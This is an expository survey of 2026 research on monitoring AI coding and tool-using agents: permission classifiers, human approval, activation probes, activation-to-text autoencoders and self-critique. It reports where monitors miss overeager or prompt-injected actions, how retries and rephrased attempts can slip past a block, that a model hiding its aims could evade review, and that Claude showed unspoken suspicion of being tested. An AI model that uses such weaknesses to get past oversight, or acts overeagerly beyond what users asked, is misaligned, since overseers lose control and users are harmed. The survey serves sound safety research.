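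Vague consent seems to be harder for models to judge than explicit consent. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents fifty scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. A refund might be allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden once the manager withdraws it. Of the eight reviewers tested, two judged all 160 cases correctly. A classifier designed to detect unsafe content approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, which supports the earlier point that content alone doesn't reveal authorization. But these scenarios state who granted what to whom, while an instruction like "Clean up the PR" leaves the reviewer to work out how far the permission extends.

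Jing and colleagues also found that a low count of allowed harmful actions can be misleading. One small model let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 cases the software blocked the operation by default because the model failed to return a readable verdict. The model allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful operations. When the researchers forced its answers into a fixed format, it allowed 71 lawful operations and still no forbidden ones.

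Adding a second reviewer didn't help much. On 1,215 requests taken from real access-control software, the best model wrongly approved one. Requiring a second model to agree prevented that error, but it also rejected 171 legitimate requests that the first model had allowed.

### An outside measurement of auto mode

Anthropic's tests covered actions that agents had attempted or that researchers had written as attacks. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined what else the classifier would have allowed. The researchers took 97 everyday tasks in areas such as banking and travel, generated tool calls that the tasks didn't need, and recorded whether each of five defenses would let them run. They counted an irreversible action that affected money or other people 27 times as much as an unnecessary read.

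With this weighting, auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls, compared with about 8% to 13% for the other four defenses in their standard configurations. A plain list of permitted tools, with no check on how the agent used them, allowed 36%. But auto mode refused only 1% to 3% of the calls the agent was entitled to make for its tasks, while the others refused between 5% and 40%. The agent completed 89.0% of its tasks with auto mode on, down from 92.4% without it.

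Users might not object to an unneeded call, and Anthropic designed auto mode to stop destructive or irreversible actions, mainly in coding. The score also covers only the calls that the researchers could get Claude to propose. Even so, the comparison suggests that auto mode interrupts less partly because it allows more unneeded calls. It also shows that auto mode gives a lot of weight to the user's words, since it allowed every call the researchers tried when they put the instruction for the call in the user's message.

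### Following 10,000 actions through Auto-review

OpenAI published a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 needed permission to leave it, and the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so people received 3 requests instead of the 720 they would have received under manual approval.

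These counts measure how often the reviewer interrupted the agent, but not whether the 7 denials were correct or whether any of the 713 approved actions were harmful. Real traffic at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions to measure recall well, so Trębacz and colleagues relied largely on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Recall on the prompt-injection cases fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though the researchers considered most of the additional misses not serious. On the hard portion of a test set called MonitoringBench, recall was 96.1%, but a harmful sequence counted as caught if the reviewer rejected just one of its actions.

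Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and auto mode caught 83%, but the two rates are not directly comparable because OpenAI used synthetic actions and Anthropic used actions from real sessions. Auto mode caught a higher share of synthetic cases (94.3%), although these tested data theft rather than overeagerness.

The reviewer also doesn't see harmful actions that an agent takes within its permitted folder, because the sandbox allows them without a request. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could stay inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look ordinary.

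### People and the classifier on the same commands

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

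The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110. The testers also grew less careful, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

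The study is good evidence that people who approve a long series of requests in an unfamiliar project stop reading them. It can't show how carefully engineers check commands on systems they own. The testers had no data to lose and knew they were in a study, though not what it measured. An engineer responsible for a live database has much more reason to read a command and knows what it would destroy. The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to judge than real overeager actions, because nobody had asked for them and there was little it could mistake for consent.

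Some evidence suggests that attentive people do better than auto mode. Auto mode missed 17% of Anthropic's set of 52 real overeager actions, some of which came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every command carefully, and it advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

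Anthropic also studied real users' sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Unlike participants in the paid study, these people were working on their own projects, but they had chosen their own mode, and users of the two modes may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it was.

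Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, based on these results, attacks devised by Apollo Research, and a set of prompt-injection trials. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward.

### What happens after a block

All three systems let the agent try again after a denial. Auto mode returns the denial with a reason and tells the agent to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Auto-review returns a reason too, and it interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry, which the reviewer still checks. Chrome's critic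 sends feedback to the planning model, which can return control to the user after repeated failures.

Retries make mistaken blocks much less disruptive, which matters on long tasks. At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of being mistakenly blocked at least once.

But retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If each attempt independently has a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. In those cases, the action would be carried out before the agent reached the limit of three consecutive denials.

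Both calculations assume that the verdicts are independent, which real ones aren't. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives bounds that hold however the verdicts depend on each other. The chance of at least one error is no lower than the chance of an error on a single action, and no higher than that chance multiplied by the number of actions. Three harmful attempts therefore have between a 17% and a 51% chance of at least one success, and 200 harmless actions have between a 0.4% and an 80% chance of at least one wrong block.

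The true figure depends on how the agent responds to a denial. If it repeats the same command, the classifier receives nearly the same text and will probably make the same decision, so the chance stays close to 17%. If the agent changes its approach after reading the reason for the denial, the new action may be safe, and approving it would be correct. But the agent may instead seek the same result by a method the classifier is worse at recognizing, and later attempts could then be more likely to pass than the first.

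False blocks are likely to cluster too, because a project that involves unusual but legitimate commands can repeatedly trigger the same mistake. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three particular harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. When an agent reaches the limit, it is probably because the classifier has made the same mistake repeatedly or the agent has kept trying blocked actions, and a person can resolve either problem.

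### Do agents accept a refusal?

OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials it receives. However, one software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests from an agent, which then continued by another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit set by those refusals.

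Agents tend to persist when nobody explains a refusal. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on coding tasks under strict operating-system limits. The agents weren't told about the limits and saw only ordinary errors when they hit them. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions. Runs that hit the network limit recorded an average of 10.5 blocked connections. Persistence was often useful here because many tasks had a permitted solution, but it becomes a problem when a block is meant to rule out the result as well as the method.

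Weaker models may be unable to find another way to complete a task after a refusal. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on airline and retail customer service, with the same model acting as agent and reviewer. The reviewer intervened often, but after a block the agent completed its task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail cases. Reviewing also doubled or nearly tripled the number of tokens used. The reviewer didn't have a strict veto, because the software ran the last proposal anyway after three rejected attempts in one turn. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), notes that nobody has independently replicated the result, and the models were far less capable than those in Codex or Claude Code.

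*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that in tests, telling an agent which part of its tool call was at fault, instead of giving a general warning, cut false blocks by more than two-thirds, to 2.9%, and raised task success to 22.1%. On unfamiliar tasks, however, success stayed at around 2% whatever feedback the agent received.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

Letting a monitor intervene can make an agent perform worse, even if the monitor predicts failures well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small "critic" model to predict whether an agent would fail at its task. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again or added a warning to the agent's text.

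Neither method improved any of the three agents on a set of questions that require several pieces of information. One agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% correct to about 38% even under the least harmful version. The critic was somewhat less accurate for this agent (AUROC 0.90), but that doesn't explain most of the drop. Another agent got 57% correct with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% when its actions were undone at random as often as the critic undid them. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent abandoned an approach that was about to produce a correct answer.

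Vasudev and colleagues express the trade-off with three quantities. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d

Intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate without it, p, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it causes to fail. In a trial on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to help. It failed 89% of the time, and the formula predicts a gain of 4 to 5 percentage points in its success rate. In the full test, the clearest gain was 2.8 points. With the same r and d, intervention would lower the success rate of an agent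 that failed only 40% of its tasks by about 29 points.

This critic predicted failure, not harm, and it intervened far more readily than a monitor that blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. Auto mode lowered task completion by much less in the *Ajar* tests, 3.4 points. An operator might also accept some lost tasks to prevent a serious accident, a benefit the formula doesn't count. But the experiment shows that AUROC can't be used to predict how much a monitor will lower task completion, because much of the effect depends on how the agent reacts to being stopped. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention before deciding whether to use it. A trial of a veto monitor would also have to count the harmful actions it prevented, which may be too rare to appear in so few tasks.

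## Probes that read the model's internal activations

A probe needs only a small calculation because it works on activations that the monitored model has to compute anyway, whereas a reviewer that reads an agent's tool calls needs at least one extra model call for each action it judges. A probe can also, in principle, score an action before there is a command for a text classifier to read, because the model has already processed the user's request and the results of earlier calls by the time it begins to write a tool call.

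Supporters also hope that activations will reveal things the text leaves out. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic considers this urgent because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down as they improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

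This argument is limited because activations add no information about the agent's next action if a monitor already has all the text available at that point. The model computes its activations from that text by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the text and a copy of the model could recompute them. Gao writes this lack of added information as I(Y; A | O) = 0, where Y is the next action, A is the activations and O is the text. A probe's advantage is practical, because the activations may already encode that a command is destructive, whereas a small text classifier might need far more training data or computation to detect this.

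A probe can add information when a text monitor receives only part of the text. For example, auto mode's classifier never receives tool results, but the agent's activations depend on them. This dependence is also a drawback, because a developer can keep a planted instruction from reaching a text classifier but not from influencing a probe on an agent that has read it.

### From activations to a score

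A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

z = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1.

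| Proposed action | Activations x | Score z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the remote branches | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| List the remote branches | (0.5, 1.0) | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 |

The monitor blocks the deletion and allows the listing at a threshold of 0.5 on p, but allows both at a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 on p is the same as a threshold of 0 on z, so the boundary between blocking and allowing is the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1. With three activations, the boundary would be a plane.

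To train the probe, developers run the monitored model on texts labelled harmful or harmless and save the activations. They then adjust the probe's parameters, w and b, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, leaving the monitored model unchanged.

Developers have to choose which layers' activations a probe reads. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list, and found that probes on fewer layers let more attacks through. They needed only about a quarter of the examples prepared for their external classifiers to train the probe, and adding more did not improve it.

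### Turning many token scores into one verdict

A probe scores every token, but the monitor has to make one decision about the whole text. Much of the work on probe design is about how to combine the scores, and the simplest method is to take their mean.

A moving average gives more weight to recent tokens. At each token j, it combines the new score z_j with the previous average:

average_j = α · z_j + (1 − α) · average_(j−1)

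The monitor then uses the highest value this average reaches. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each new token counts for half of the updated average.

An attention probe learns a second set of weights, which determine how much each token counts. It outputs the weighted average Σ a_j z_j / Σ a_j, where z_j is the score of token j and a_j is the importance the probe assigns to that token. A monitor can instead use only the highest token score.

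Suppose ordinary tokens score −2, harmful tokens score 4, and the monitor blocks any text whose combined score exceeds 2. The attention probe gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. The last column shows the highest average score over any 10 consecutive tokens.

| Text | Mean | Moving average | Attention | Maximum | 10-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful tokens and 2 ordinary ones | 3.00 | 3.99 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
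| The same 10 harmful tokens in a text of 10,000 | −1.99 | 3.99 | −1.45 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 4 by mistake | −2.00 | 1.00 | −1.94 | 4.00 | −1.40 |

All five methods catch the short request. In the long text, the mean falls almost to the score of an ordinary token, because 9,990 harmless tokens outweigh the 10 harmful ones. Attention has the same problem, and would have to give each harmful token about 2,000 times the weight of an ordinary one to cross the threshold. The maximum preserves the harmful passage's high score, but a single mistakenly high score is enough to block a harmless text, and a longer text is more likely to contain one.

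Real probes showed both problems. On very long prompts, Kramár and colleagues' mean probe missed 99% of attacks, while one probe based on maximums flagged 82% of harmless prompts. The design they selected for further tests resembles the one in the last column. It calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest result, so a harmful passage has to be sustained to trigger the probe, but distant text can't dilute its score.

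An attention probe can also learn to handle long prompts if it is trained on long examples. But the saved activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's processors, and training cost 22 times as much. The window design did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

A probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This selection typically reduced their weighted error by 0.003, whereas switching from the linear mean probe to the best design reduced it by 0.039.

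### Why a harmless opening should score as harmless

Google's probes score a finished prompt, while Anthropic's probe has to score a reply as the model writes it. This makes training harder, because each training example has only one label for the complete exchange. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier had the same problem.

Two replies might begin with the same paragraph about the history of industrial chemistry, after which one gives weapon instructions and the other stays harmless. Standard training labels that paragraph 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The best score the probe can give it is 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless in both. A monitor with such a probe would have to interrupt harmless replies or use a higher threshold, which would let more harmful text through.

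Cunningham and colleagues smoothed the scores by averaging z over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one stray high score wouldn't cause a whole reply to be flagged. When running the probe, they replaced the window with a moving average, which requires the system to store only one number between tokens.

They also weighted the training penalty at each token by how harmful the probe currently considers the text:

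loss = Σ_t w_t · (error between the label and the prediction at token t)

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here z̄_t is the smoothed score, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. If a reply has just two positions, an opening with a smoothed score of −4 and a later passage with a score of 3, the later passage gets e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of the opening. The errors below use cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability.

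| Label of the whole reply | Error at the opening | Error at the later passage | Ordinary average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.02 | 0.05 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | 0.02 | 3.05 | 1.53 | 3.05 |

In the harmful reply, the probe classifies both parts correctly. The ordinary average still penalizes it heavily for treating the opening as harmless, but the weighted loss gives almost no weight to that position. In the harmless reply, the probe misclassifies the later passage, and the weighted loss penalizes this mistake about twice as much as the ordinary average does. This weighting fits how the probe is used, since one confident mistake stops the rest of the reply.

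On a fixed collection of jailbreak attempts, each change alone reduced the share that succeeded, and the two together reduced it most. With both changes and activations from all layers, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded.

### What a probe costs, and what it adds to a classifier

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

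To use a probe, the system has to copy activations out of the model as it runs. Gao measured this step for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and found no detectable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight. Only whoever runs the model can train or use a probe, because a customer who receives only text doesn't have the activations.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe's accuracy with that of the two external classifiers from their earlier cascade, using about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. They set every monitor to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger one, which they had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it also flagged more harmless science requests.

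Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers cost more but gave only a modest improvement, probably because they ranked the jailbreak attempts more similarly than the probe and the Haiku classifier did. Suppose the system blocks a reply when the average of two monitors' scores is above 0, and one monitor gives a harmful reply −1. If the other gives it 3, the average is 1 and the system blocks the reply. If the other misses the same attack and also gives −1, the average is still −1 and the reply gets through.

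The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same exchanges they used to compare the pairs, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it should. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. A more serious limitation is that the attacks were recorded, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. The live red-teaming described earlier is a harder test of the combined system. On the recorded attacks, running the Haiku classifier only when the probe's score was high was more robust than using the classifier alone, and took about a hundredth of the compute.

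### Google's cascade for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested their two-threshold cascade on requests whose answers could help with cyberattacks. The cascade sent uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt asking it to classify the request.

The selected probe was already competitive with Flash. Both missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, while Flash flagged 14.1%. But the probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, compared with 0.3% for Flash. That difference matters because ordinary requests make up most of the traffic, and the researchers weighted false alarms on them ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The weighted error was 2.6% for the probe and 2.0% for Flash.

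When the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash, its error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also do better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, because its wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe. The uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini.

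### Do probes work on an agent's tool calls?

The probes in the Google study screened what users typed, and those in Anthropic's study screened exchanges about weapons. Neither study tested whether a probe can detect when an agent is about to take a harmful action. Several 2026 studies did, mostly in cases of prompt injection, and their results are much less encouraging.

Suppose an agent reads an email that contains a planted instruction to forward the user's files, but ignores it and carries on with its task. There is nothing to block, but a probe that detects the planted instruction would still raise an alarm. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested whether probes can distinguish an agent's exposure to such an instruction from its decision to obey it.

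The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on office tasks from a prompt-injection test called AgentDojo. The model obeyed the planted instruction in 141 cases and ignored it in 99. Another 40 cases contained no attack. Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, to separate unsafe cases from all others. It distinguished attacked cases from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But when Sinha used only attacked cases and activations from before the action, its AUROC for predicting whether the model would obey was 0.67.

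Sinha then trained probes only on attacked cases, so they could no longer rely on whether an attack was present. The best reached an AUROC of 0.853, and the figures for two other small models were 0.896 and 0.912. So the activations did contain a signal about what the agent would do, but the original probes had largely failed to learn it.

However, a simple text classifier did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.855, using only the frequencies of words and word pairs in what the model had read. When Sinha tested both on user tasks absent from their training data, the probe averaged 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. This is what one would expect from Gao's argument about information if the relevant clues were easy to find in the text.

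Predicting the action early also has limited value for a veto monitor, which can wait until the agent has written the call. In Sinha's tests, a list of unsafe tools caught every harmful call at that point, because the harm lay in the choice of tool. Early prediction would be more useful where the call itself looks ordinary, as when an agent deletes branches that the user may or may not have meant it to delete. But a probe trained to detect whether an agent has obeyed a planted instruction may not detect whether it has gone beyond the user's wishes.

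Gao's tests on AgentDojo show how hard it is to turn such a score into a decision. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at one task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. The study's main probe caught two, the same number as a monitor that used the visible text. When Gao set the main probe's threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught about half of the 38, but its actual false-alarm rate was nearly 19%.

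Part of the difficulty is finding enough data to set the threshold. Suppose a developer sets it at the highest score among n independent harmless cases. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance that none of those cases exceeded the threshold would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n is at least 59. By the same standard, a rate of 0.4%, like auto mode's, would require about 750 cases. In a second test, with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 cases and therefore set no threshold.

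Activations were more useful in Gao's two tests without tool calls. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, adding them to a text monitor raised recall from 38% to 64% for detecting high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for predicting whether a model would refuse a request. The AgentDojo results come from one small model and one kind of attack, so they don't show that probes fail on agents in general.

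For some purposes, it is enough to detect that an agent has been exposed to a prompt injection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a defense in which a probe's alarm causes the software to insert a passage of cautionary reasoning before the agent chooses its next action, rather than block anything. A false alarm then adds a little text, and the agent can continue with its task.

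Other researchers use probes to find faulty tool calls. According to *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes on a model's middle layers detected types of error missing from their training data. This is useful for reliability, but a correctly formed call can still be harmful. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting an attack from detecting an erroneous action.

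### Translating activations into text

A probe outputs a score for a property that its developers chose in advance. The score comes with no explanation, and it doesn't cover problems the probe wasn't trained to detect. Researchers have therefore built tools that describe activations in words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations from one token and writes a description of them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the original activations. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery accurate:

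loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to label what the activations mean. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a readable or truthful description, because the two copies could in principle develop a code that only they can read. The researchers discourage this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalizing the verbalizer for straying too far from the style of those summaries.

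The descriptions seem to capture things that models leave unwritten. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. There is no direct way to check what a model suspected, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became rarer when they made the test scenarios more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected real suspicion.

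The descriptions can also be wrong, and sometimes include details that are not in the text, such as a particular king when the passage names only a dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers investigating a past incident can look for this repetition and check the claims by other methods. A veto monitor has much less opportunity to do this because it must decide about one action within moments.

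The compute required is another obstacle, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens to describe the activations at a single token. At 300 tokens per description, describing every token of a 1,000-token script would mean generating 300,000 tokens. A monitor could instead examine only a few positions, such as the last token before a tool call.

Sinha tried roughly that, training a classifier on the descriptions from a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Before an attacked agent acted, the classifier predicted whether it would obey with an AUROC of 0.57, little better than guessing. The best probe on the activations themselves had reached 0.853, so the descriptions had lost most of the useful signal. The classifier was simple and the model was small, so a better version might recover more.

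Anthropic used the descriptions to audit Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but in May 2026 it considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training and was working to make them cheaper and more reliable. In December, Lindsey said that one current focus of the company's interpretability team was monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words.

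## Self-critique: the model judges its own proposed action

A developer can also ask a model to judge its own proposed action. This self-critique needs no labelled examples or access to activations, so even a customer who can only exchange text with the model can use it.

Supporters' best argument for self-critique is that the agent has context a separate reviewer may lack. In the earlier example of "job abc123", the agent has the list of jobs, which auto mode's classifier never receives, as well as the user's messages and the plan behind the cancellation. The designer of a separate reviewer has to decide in advance which of this material to pass on, and may leave out the detail that matters.

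Self-critique can also require little extra computation, because the system has already processed the conversation and a question at the end can reuse the stored computation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, list this saving as an advantage of the method but warn that it probably comes with lower accuracy.

The monitor also improves with the agent, because a model that gets better at predicting what a command will do should get better at judging whether to run it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study, found that more capable models were much better at identifying harm, and that step-by-step reasoning helped the larger ones further. An external classifier, by contrast, can fall behind the model it guards unless its developer keeps retraining it.

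### One email in four forms

Suppose a manager tells an email assistant to "send the supplier whatever they need for Thursday." The supplier asks for the latest drawings, and the assistant finds them in a file marked confidential. When the assistant is about to forward the file, self-critique can take four forms.

| Form | What the model sees when it judges | What a "no" does |
|---|---|---|
| Check inside the reasoning | The conversation and its own plan, before it writes the tool call | Advises the model, which can still go ahead |
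| Verdict in the same response | The same material and the call it has just written | Blocks the call, if the software reads the verdict first |
| Follow-up question in the next turn | The conversation, with the call as its own previous reply | Blocks the call, if the software has held it |
| Critique-and-revise loop | The conversation, its draft and its own criticism | Changes the next draft |

In the first form, the model might reason that the manager never mentioned confidential files, and write to the manager instead of the supplier. The software acts only on the resulting message, so if the model skips the check, or notices the problem and forwards the file anyway, the software still sends the email.

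In the second form, the model writes the forwarding call and rates its risk in the same response, say at 8 out of 10. If the threshold is 5, the software holds the email back.

The third form needs two steps. The software holds the call, asks the model how risky the call is and waits for the answer. If it forwarded the file before asking, a risk score of 8 would come too late to prevent a leak. If it asked about the call in a new conversation, the same model would act as a separate reviewer, like those described earlier.

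In the fourth form, the model criticizes its draft and rewrites it, perhaps replacing the drawings with a summary that the supplier can use. This may be more helpful than a refusal. But the loop produces only drafts, with no verdict on whether to send them, so the software sends the last one even if the file is still attached. To turn the loop into a veto monitor, a developer has to add a final yes-or-no question and make the software enforce the answer.

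### Critique and revision, 2022 to 2023

Bai and colleagues used the critique-and-revise loop to produce training data. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and a helpful-only model recommends an app. When asked what is wrong with its reply, the model writes that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. When asked to rewrite the reply, it advises the user against the idea. They then trained a model on the request and the rewritten reply, without the critique. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing one of 16 written principles at random for each round.

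The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. Larger models did almost as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a revision. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the request to rewrite, whether or not the model had correctly identified the problem. A veto monitor, however, depends on accurate critiques, because an overstated one would block a harmless action.

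Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, ran a similar loop while the model was answering:

feedback_t = M(feedback instructions, x, y_t)

y_(t+1) = M(revision instructions, x, y_0, feedback_0, …, y_t, feedback_t)

Here M is the model, x is the request and y_t is draft t. The loop ends when the feedback meets a stopping condition or after four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. When GPT-4 had to fit up to 30 given concepts into a sentence, its score rose from 15% to 45%.

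On math problems, however, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT responded to 94% of its own solutions with feedback amounting to "everything looks good", although about a quarter of them were wrong. As a monitor for mathematical errors, it would therefore have had a recall of at most 24%, even if every solution it criticized was wrong.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that self-correction could make answers worse. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. On 200 school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

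Earlier studies had reported gains partly because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-4 reached 97.5% under this setup, which prevented it from changing an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues also re-examined the sentence-writing task from *Self-Refine*. With clearer instructions, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. Some of the original gain had come from not telling the model what the task required until the feedback stage.

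### Do reasoning models catch their own mistakes?

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and this reasoning often includes doubts and changes of direction. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether such training affects self-correction by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contained the error, such as a claim that one plus one is three. In the other, the error appeared in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

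blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors.

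Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. Ordinary training conversations rarely contain corrections, while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Training one small model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. On two of the three test sets, one 70-billion-parameter model recovered from slightly more errors in its own reply than in the user's message.

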